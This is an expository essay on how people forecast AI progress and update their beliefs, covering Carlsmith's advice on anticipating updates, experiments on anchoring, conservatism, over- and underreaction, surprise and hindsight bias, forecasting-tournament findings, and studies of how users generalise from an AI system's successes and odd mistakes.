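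The last piece of advice, which limits the rest, is that a person who discovers that an old estimate was much too low should say "oops" and adopt the better one. Moving only part of the way to look consistent would be a second error.

### Testing the argument

A large update can be justified. With the same 40% and 10% as in the example, someone who thought an impressive model only 5% likely should have started at 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11.5%, and should move to 40% if the model appears. An outsider who sees only the jump can't tell this person from one who expected the model and failed to think ahead. Caplan's bet shows that he had not expected an A so soon, so he had good reason to make a large update. Without such a record, hindsight bias makes it hard for even the forecaster to know what they had expected.

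Close observers were sometimes surprised for good reasons too. One reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021 that progress was bound to stall because of cost. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Later estimates put the doubling time at 6 to 10 months, and researchers found they could get more out of the same computing power than earlier formulas implied. People who shortened their timelines on learning this were responding to new information.

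Several updates in the same direction do not prove an error either. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is now 8%. You will most likely pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your estimated risk will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe can expect to become more worried as it approaches. But the likely rise in the boat example is two percentage points, which would not justify a jump to 50%.

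Another reader pointed to work in macroeconomics showing that forecasters who are learning about a slowly changing trend can miss in the same direction for years, even if they use each piece of evidence properly. This matters for AI because both individuals and surveyed experts moved their forecasts earlier after ChatGPT. Deciding whether they moved them too much takes a formal test on a long series of forecasts, which one person's story can't provide.

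Frequent swings are harder to defend. Carlsmith admitted that his own worry varied from day to day, and wrote that this was fine as long as the averages worked out. A reader replied, and Carlsmith agreed, that the averages cannot work out if the swings are regular. If you think a claim is 20% likely, the chance that you will rise to 30% is at most 2 in 3. The chance of then falling back to 20% is at most 7 in 8, since your confidence that the claim is false would have to grow from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent.

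Grace had suggested to him that this likely happens because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a forecaster whose estimate rises with every impressive demonstration and falls the following week would do better to use their average estimate over a month or two than today's.

The 40% estimate is the weakest part of the method. People have to predict their own reaction to something they haven't seen, and Carlsmith's experience suggests that they are bad at this. The reaction may also be wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but who shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. He generally trusts his future self, who will have more information, but he calls this a judgment call. But Lemoine had more direct contact with LaMDA than almost any of his critics, and this didn't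 make his evidence better.

The calculation should use the figure you would still accept after the novelty had worn off. If you expect to say 40% in the first week but settle at 20%, your estimate today should be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%, or 15%. That is a smaller correction than the one to 25% in the original example. A person who can't guess where they would settle can't calculate a precise estimate this way.

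### From risk to capability

Carlsmith wrote about the danger of AI, which is a different question from what AI will be able to do. Someone can predict the capabilities of every new model correctly and still think the case for catastrophe is weak. The two questions are easily confused in public statements. In October 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate (Benčić 2026, *Čuveni nobelovac*). That figure combines beliefs about how capable AI will become with beliefs about whether people can control it, so nobody can infer a date for general AI from it.

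The averaging rule and the 1-in-x limit hold for probabilities of any kind, so they also apply to capability. The warning about gut feelings applies too, and is easier to act on for capability than for danger. No agreed measurement shows how dangerous AI has become, but a forecaster can write down the score they expect the next model to get on a given test, as Cotra did for time horizons, and then check whether the result was really a surprise.

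Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do a certain job by the end of 2028. They also think there is a 60% chance that the next model will keep to the current trend, which would raise their estimate to 36%, and a 40% chance that it will fall short, which would lower it to 21%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 30%, as they should. An impressive model that is on trend should therefore raise the estimate by only six points, even if it feels astonishing to use. Only a result well above the trend, which this simple forecast leaves out, would justify a much larger increase.

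The waterfall example needs qualifying, because steady progress does not always raise the probability that something will happen by a deadline. The probability can rise as expected obstacles fail to appear, but each passing month also leaves less time for the event to happen.

The pattern Carlsmith described has continued. Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Anyone who has been surprised in the same direction several times since GPT-4 has good reason to widen their range of forecasts for the next model before they see it.

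## What experiments show about surprise, anchoring and revising beliefs

Carlsmith noticed that his gut feelings lagged behind his explicit beliefs, but one person's experience can't show how common or large such errors are. Psychologists have measured them since the 1960s, mostly with tasks in which the experimenter knows the correct probability. Few of these tasks involve AI, so applying the results to AI forecasts takes some judgment.

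### Anchoring and conservatism

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting number or impression. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

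Later researchers have mostly put the anchor in the question instead of using a wheel to produce it. In the Many Labs project of 2014, Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, after giving them a figure that was far too low or far too high. They found stronger anchoring than the study they were repeating. The evidence for prices is more mixed. Economists who repeated a well-known experiment on what people would pay for ordinary goods found much smaller effects than the original.

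Asking when advanced AI will arrive is closer to the first kind of question, because people have to estimate a number they don't know. Someone who is asked "before or after 2050?" and then gives a date is doing the same two-step task as people in the wheel experiment. A bad first experience with a chatbot may also act as an anchor, but these experiments tested only numerical anchors.

People can also revise their beliefs too little in response to plainly relevant evidence. The psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism, and his standard example uses two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue, and the task is to estimate the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

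Each red chip multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones:

odds = 1 × (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

That is a probability of 29.6/30.6, or about 97%. Most people say 70% to 80%. The right answer after a single red chip is 70%, so a person who says 70% here has treated a surplus of four red chips as a surplus of one. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, Edwards reported that changes of opinion were orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule required, but too small. He roughly estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

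Some of this caution may be sensible outside the laboratory, where evidence, unlike chips drawn from a bag, can be selected or interdependent. If ten people praise the same AI demonstration, their opinions are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Why people also overreact

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people became less conservative as each piece of evidence became less informative. This early result suggests that conservatism is not a reason to react more strongly to all evidence.

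Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguished the strength of evidence, or how extreme it looks, from its weight, or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the praise is and weight is how far the writer can be trusted. People pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) illustrates this with a coin that lands either 70% heads or 70% tails. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters. That makes 32 heads in 60 flips (a surplus of four) stronger evidence than four heads in five (a surplus of three), though the short run looks more convincing. If both biases are equally likely at the start, the odds that the coin favors heads are (7/3)³, or 12.7, after the short run and 29.6 after the long one, which are probabilities of 93% and 97%.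 The long run is exactly as strong as Edwards's eight red chips in 12, though it looks like almost no evidence.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) tested how people respond to weak and strong evidence, meaning evidence with a low or high likelihood ratio, however striking it looks. They recruited 500 people online and described two decks of cards to them, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability of each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so nobody could easily work out the exact answer.

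Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers is

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

On this curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 53% moves them to about 54%, while one that should move them to 95% moves them only to 88%. People switch from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier researchers had missed the overreaction because none of the comparable experiments had used a ratio below 1.5.

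Their explanation is that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea how far it should move them. People therefore tend to treat evidence as moderately strong, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Under the same theory, people who are also unsure of the direction should mostly underreact. This exception could matter when people see an AI system solve a hard problem and fail an easy one, a case researchers have studied separately.

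The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to update a team's chance of winning after each event in a game. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities in financial markets, so the researchers used a different test there. If forecasts are rational, the squared changes in a probability should on average add up to the uncertainty they remove. A forecast of 50% starts with 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, of uncertainty. A single jump to 0% or 100% removes all of it, and the squared change is also 0.25. If a forecast swings between 50% and 60%, each swing adds 0.01, so 25 swings add up to 0.25 even though the outcome is still uncertain. The beliefs implied by about 20 years of stock-index option prices moved too much when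 the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the card experiment.

AI forecasts often look months or years ahead, and overreaction is the more likely error at that range. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that surveys of economic forecasters mostly show overreaction, especially at longer horizons. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the evidence is noisy.

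### One vivid output or many benchmark results

A single astonishing output from an AI system is like four heads in five coin flips, because it looks extreme but rests on few observations. A long series of modest benchmark gains is more like 32 heads in 60 flips. Griffin and Tversky's results suggest that people will overweight the single output and underweight the series of gains.

People's final beliefs may also depend on whether they consider a series of results together or one at a time. Suppose 15 independent benchmark results each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for some claim about AI. Their combined ratio is 1.2¹⁵, or about 15, which should move a forecaster from 50% to 94%. If the card-experiment curve applied here, a forecaster who treated all 15 as one piece of evidence would move only to 87%, while one who updated after each result would overreact slightly each time and end at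 97%. The experiment didn't test such sequences, so these figures are only illustrative.

Benchmark results are also rarely independent, since the same model often produces many of them. If the 15 results carried only as much information as five independent ones, their combined ratio would be about 2.5, and the forecaster should raise the probability only to 71%. One vivid output with a ratio of 2 would justify 67%. A long series can therefore be much better evidence than one output, or hardly better at all, depending on how much new information each result adds.

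People find it especially hard to combine evidence for something they consider very unlikely. Piccione and Rubinstein report in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. For example, suppose a claim starts at 1% and there are two independent signs, each ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first sign raises the probability to only about 9%, but the second raises it to about 50%. A forecaster who dismisses each sign because the claim still looks unlikely will never reach 50%.

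### What surprise measures

Psychologists disagree about whether surprise measures how improbable an event had seemed. Some have defined it roughly that way, as a response to a low-probability event or a failed expectation. Others think it depends on how easily people can make sense of what happened. *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* (Foster and Keane, 2015) argues that the feeling of surprise is a person's estimate of how much mental work it will take to explain an event. In eight experiments testing this, people were more surprised when the task made explaining harder, and less surprised when they already had part of an explanation.

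If you come back to your parked car and find it gone, you can immediately think of an explanation, such as thieves or a tow truck. If you find that it has changed colour, you can't think of one, so you will be more surprised even if you had considered both events about equally unlikely. The view that surprise depends on how improbable an event is and the view that it depends on how hard the event is to explain are compatible, because improbable events are often hard to explain. But probability and ease of explanation differ often enough that a forecaster shouldn't infer an event's probability from how surprised they feel.

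This account fits several of the AI cases. Weizenbaum expected people to stop being impressed by ELIZA once they understood how it worked, and Kasparov was reassured when he learned that Deep Blue had calculated its pawn sacrifice. In both cases, only the explanation of the output changed. Carlsmith could predict that models would improve but couldn't explain in any detail how a network produced its output, which may be why the better models still felt unreal to him.

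A person who says "I can't believe it did that" may therefore mean that they don't know how the system did it, which is weak evidence about what the system will do next. Munnich and Ranney, in *Learning From Surprise*, still think surprise is useful, because it can help people identify which of their beliefs to revise. They warn that people tend to find things implausible when they are hard to explain, and recommend thinking through alternative outcomes before learning the answer, which is close to Carlsmith's advice.

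### Remembering what one used to think

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that one would have predicted it. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published an early demonstration in 1975. Before Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they had asked students how likely various outcomes were, and they later asked the students to recall their answers. For events the students thought had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had.

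Other experimenters tell one group the outcome, ask them to answer as if they didn't know it, and compare them with a group that doesn't know it. Ermark and Fiedler, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias with both methods in one experiment. They also reversed the usual order, asking first for a judgment with the outcome and then for one without it, and people's probabilities fell again. Some of the bias may therefore come from how people interpret the question, and not only from damaged memory.

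Surprise can weaken or reverse hindsight bias. Müller and Stahlberg, in *The role of surprise in hindsight bias*, propose that people use surprise as a clue to how far their prediction was from the outcome. If they feel astonished, they infer that they can't have expected it, and may remember being more sceptical than they were. But surprise also makes people look for an explanation. The psychologist Mark Pezzo has argued that if they find a good one, the outcome starts to seem inevitable and the bias returns, but that if they don't, the bias stays small or reverses.

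The same person's account could therefore change over time. A mathematician may say "I would have given this no chance" on the day a model solves a famous problem, then say "it was clearly coming" a year later, after seeing an explanation of how the model did it. Nobody has tested whether AI turning-point reports follow this sequence, but it would produce both the exaggerated scepticism and the shell game discussed at the start.

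These errors matter because readers often judge the strength of the evidence by the size of the reported change. Suppose someone moved from 20% to 60%. Their odds rose from 0.25 to 1.5, so they treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 6. Misremembering the 20% as 40% would lower the implied ratio to 2.25, while misremembering it as 5% would raise it to 28.5. Dated records like Caplan's bet and Cotra's prediction avoid this problem.

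### What forecasting tournaments found

Forecasting tournaments keep such records automatically, and they test people on real events instead of cards and chips. The largest study of belief updating in a tournament is *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). It used data from the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. Questions were typically open for about three months, and forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked.

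The main analysis covered 515 people who worked alone. They made two forecasts per question on average, and a typical revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, made about five forecasts per question after earning that status, and their revisions averaged 11 points. By then they also worked in teams, so not all of the difference reflects individual habits.

Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in two, measuring updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, to avoid judging a habit and its results on the same questions. People who revised more often, and in smaller steps, tended to be more accurate. Those who did both had an average Brier score of 0.292, against 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent revisions. The tournament's version of the score is double the one used earlier, so a constant forecast of 50% earns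 0.5. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

The study suggests that most forecasters would benefit from making larger revisions. The people who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made them 0.3% better. About 65% of participants would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones.

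The forecasts nevertheless moved too much over time, by the same test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to option prices. A forecaster who goes back and forth on news that doesn't matter can move too much and still end up too close to the starting point. People who made large revisions had by far the most excess movement.

In the experimental part of the study, the organisers randomly chose about half of the participants to receive an hour of training on topics such as base rates, the long-run frequencies of similar events. Trained forecasters were more accurate and their revisions were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues attribute about 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions, with a confidence interval of 9% to 55%. They did not randomize the size of the revisions, so some of that share may come from better starting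 estimates.

Forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than others, but their last forecasts were much better. They also read more of the news links the tournament provided. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, had already found that frequent updating was one of the habits that predicted accuracy.

### When the quantity can jump

The rules of probability allow large revisions. A forecast about a drug trial may reasonably stay near 50% for months, then go to 95% on the day the results come out. Small revisions work when information arrives gradually, but information about AI capability may not always arrive that way.

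Massey and Wu designed a task in which the world can change suddenly. A computer starts by drawing balls from a mostly red urn, and before each draw there is some chance that it switches permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants estimate the probability that the switch has happened. If q is the chance of switching before each draw, and d is how many times more likely a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one, two blue balls in a row give odds of

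[q·d² + q(1 − q)·d] / (1 − q)²

The first term covers a switch before the first ball, the second covers a switch between the two balls, and the denominator covers no switch. If the urns are 60% one colour and the chance of switching is 5%, the odds are about 0.2 and the probability is 17%. If the urns are 90% one colour and the chance is 20%, the odds are 27.6 and the probability is 97%. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives 92% for the second case, but the formula gives that figure for a 10% chance of switching.

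Two identical balls can thus justify very different conclusions, depending on the urns and the chance of switching, but people respond mostly to the balls and too little to these conditions. Massey and Wu's 40 participants underreacted in 11 of 12 conditions, most strongly where change was common and the balls were informative. Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 rounds each under fixed conditions, with feedback after every round. Practice reduced the students' errors only modestly. They still overreacted when change was rare and the balls were weak evidence, and underreacted when change was common and the balls were strong evidence.

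To apply this to AI, a forecaster needs to estimate how often capability jumps and how clearly a given output would reveal a jump. A hand-picked demonstration is like a ball from a 60% urn, because a company could probably have found one whether or not its model was much better than the last. A large gain on a fresh test with a published failure rate is closer to a ball from a 90% urn. If jumps are at all common, a forecaster who allows only small revisions will respond far too slowly to test results like these.

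Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply where large shifts are far more common. They think their results would hold if more questions had ended in change, but their breakdown by question type gives only limited support for this. On questions with a deadline where the status quo held (73% of the total), small revisions clearly predicted accuracy. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That second group included only 165 forecasters and mixed questions that ended in change with questions where timing was irrelevant, so it isn't a clean test of what happens when large shifts are common. Frequent updating predicted accuracy almost equally well in both groups.

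## How people generalise from an AI system's successes and failures

In the card and urn experiments, people knew how each draw related to the question they were answering. But people who watch an AI system solve a problem rarely know what its success implies about other problems. Turning-point reports depend on that inference, because their writers see a system do A and conclude that it can also do B. Kasparov reasoned this way when he assumed that a machine able to find a difficult bishop move would not miss a draw that was easier to find.

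Generalising from success or failure on one task to performance on others works fairly well when judging people, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions. AI systems' abilities are often much more uneven. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business school's operations course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

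### Measuring the inference

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people using a model's answer to one question to predict how it would answer another. They call the way people make these predictions the "human generalisation function", written b(x | x′, f). This is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

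Participants recruited online first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering school and professional subjects and the other made up of tasks chosen to be hard for language models.

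In a pilot, most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. Few people think, for example, that a correct answer about a sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the data in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they drew most of the next batch from the tenth of pairs it scored as most likely to do so. Because of this selection, the dataset can't show how often people generalise in ordinary use, though it can show which successes and failures they generalise from.

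People's inferences were fairly regular. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model's first answer was correct. Failures also seemed to matter more than successes. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

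These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic and gives it nothing else, so it gets every problem right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are equal numbers of each, the second model gets a third of its problems wrong.

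Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two such models, provided neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions produces this reversal. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions that way. The researchers also scored eight real models using BERT's estimates of what people would believe, without letting anyone choose tasks. The score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and it can give more weight to doubt where mistakes are more serious.

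GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, for users who would rely on a model if they were more than 50% confident in it. For users who required 99% confidence, it scored worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 would serve cautious users badly. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. Their estimated doubt was therefore about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a very small gap to estimate from 500 pairs of questions. The score also barely reflects the fact that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes.

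The scores are better evidence that people trusted all eight models too much, since they gave a roughly 60% chance of a correct answer even on questions the models got wrong. For example, when Llama-2, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it would solve an arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but failed an almost identical one.

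### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation for many of these mistakes. In their model, people assume that any problem-solver has a single level of ability within a subject, and that tasks run from easy to hard. People therefore treat success as stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure as stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Examiners use the same assumptions to score school tests, and they are reasonable for human pupils.

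With AI, the trouble is that people can see how hard a task is for humans but not how hard it is for the system. They mix the two:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 1 assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for AI.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose you think a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. Under a human pattern, a strong system solves 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one solves 50% and 10%. Under a flat pattern, a strong system solves 75% of tasks, however hard they are for people, and a weak one solves 30%. The average success rates are the same under both patterns.

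If you see the system solve a hard task, the likelihood ratio in favour of "strong" is 60/10, or 6, under the human pattern. Under the flat pattern it is only 75/30, or 2.5. The probability that the system is strong therefore rises from 50% to 86% in the first case and 71% in the second. If you instead see it fail an easy task, the probability falls to 17% under the human pattern and 26% under the flat one. The expectations for the next task differ even more:

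| Chance of solving the next task | Before | After a hard-task success | After an easy-task failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pattern, easy task | 70% | 84% | 57% |
| Human pattern, hard task | 35% | 53% | 18% |
| Flat pattern, any task | 53% | 62% | 42% |

If the flat pattern is correct, then after the success a person who assumes the human pattern will expect the system to solve 84% of easy tasks, when the right figure is 62%. After the failure, they will expect it to solve 18% of hard tasks, when the right figure is 42%. One striking output can therefore make someone overrate AI on routine work, and one silly mistake can make them underrate it on difficult work.

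Seeing a system succeed at a hard task and fail at an easy one is also evidence about which pattern applies. This combination has a probability of 5.5% under the human pattern and about 20% under the flat one. Someone who was 80% sure of the human pattern should then be only about 53% sure.

### Testing projection in the laboratory

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their model with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got each problem wrong, then gave all the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, and its failure rate stayed at about 20% however hard the problems were for people.

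Next, 911 people solved some of the problems themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their estimates fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest. They overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply. But among the tenth of this second group who thought most highly of the people they were judging, the decline was almost the same as for ChatGPT. Many participants may have pictured ChatGPT as a person very good at mathematics.

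About 800 participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another. The fitted results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised their confidence about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered their confidence about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that a success on a hard problem may have had more influence partly because it looked similar to the problems participants were predicting, which were all hard.

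These beliefs were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5, but they weren't necessarily unreasonable. Nobody had told the participants that the model's success rate was similar on tasks people find easy and tasks they find hard, and this isn't true in other settings. On METR's software tasks, for example, AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, although results vary among tasks of similar length. Human difficulty can therefore help predict an AI system's average success rate even if it doesn't reliably predict success on any single task. Dreyfuss and Raux also say that their test of an older model is not meant to describe the best current systems.

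### Whether experience corrects the mistake

People might stop projecting once they have seen enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by giving participants 60 problems, half from an easy set that humans solved 78% of the time and half from a hard set that humans solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each set. For each problem, participants chose a human or the AI to solve it, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

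The best choice was to use humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which would give 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 from using AI for everything. According to the theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI can never settle on this split. Such a person would conclude from the AI's better performance on hard problems that it has more ability than humans, and so must do better on easy ones too.

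The researchers described the AI to one group as an assistant called Morgan and to the other as a black box. After all 60 problems, 34% of the Morgan group still gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group, while 55% and 73% respectively chose the best split. The human-like presentation thus seems to have encouraged projection, although each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group also over-used the AI less, but did not choose the best split more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the two sets of problems by school level in the second sample.

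*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from January 2023 in which people were also slow to adjust their expectations. The 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated the score of either another person or an AI system. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat them by three questions per set, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic.

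Those who did get feedback adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. After 16 sets, they still rated the accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than they rated similarly accurate people. Many people thus began by expecting AI to be uniformly good, an expectation that its uneven capabilities are bound to contradict eventually.

### Reactions to strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound but sometimes answers the wrong question. When asked which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to give the first.

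The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey, an AI system. Everyone read the same three helpful conversations first, then one of two sets of equally useless answers to the same two questions. One group read answers that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and the other read answers that were harder to understand as human mistakes. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones.

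At the end, parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, against 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) used it. Because so few people used Dewey, the difference in use is much less reliable than the difference in choices.

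Dewey was very accurate. Colloquy's *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism* reports that users found its answers helpful 95% of the time. That supports the view that people gave the strange mistakes too much weight, but it doesn't prove it. A strange mistake might still be a sign that the matching works badly for a certain kind of question, even if it works well for most. To rule this out, someone would have to compare Dewey's failure rates on questions similar to those in each group.

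### Updating from one answer to the next

Experiments so far have mostly examined which results people learn from. In their February 2026 study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how much people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy after each result. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with what appeared to be one AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, and after each trial they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

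The benchmark for these estimates treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers. If the starting belief is p and it counts as S answers, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones Bayes' rule gives

belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who starts at 60% and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers should fall to 6/11, or about 55%, after one mistake. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark, which would leave this person at about 57%. Edwards found the same conservatism with poker chips.

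The researchers worked out S by asking participants in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The benchmark therefore partly compares people's reactions with their own predictions, and they seem to have expected to react more strongly than they did. Carlsmith's method of updating in advance depends on this kind of prediction.

Participants also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. For each additional ten points of belief in the AI at the end of one task, their belief at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because a good record on pictures need not predict accuracy on grammar. But some carry-over can be reasonable when people use one assistant for several tasks, because its abilities may be related. It misled participants in this experiment because the researchers had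 set the AI's accuracy on each task separately.

In August 2026 the same researchers reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), so this second paper does not independently confirm the first. They found that 67.3% of the changes in belief were exactly zero. They also measured the slope between actual and Bayesian movement, where 1 would mean moving exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires. The slope was 0.494 over all the reports they could compare with the benchmark, but 0.949 among those that had moved. The average of about half therefore combined many reports that did not move with a smaller number that moved by roughly the right amount.

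The reanalysis doesn't show that people learn correctly whenever they learn, because selecting only the reports that changed excludes cases where someone should have changed their mind but didn't. That exclusion automatically raises the slope. Some people who reported no change may also have changed their minds slightly and not bothered to enter it. The reanalysis still matters for turning-point reports. People who don't change their minds rarely write about it, so public accounts could be full of large updates even if most users barely react to what they see.

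The outputs that did change people's reports were mostly those far from what they had expected. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (July 2026) found something similar with advice whose source people didn't understand. They showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each one was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's prediction of whether the person was over 21 and could revise their estimate. They left it unchanged 78.6% of the time.

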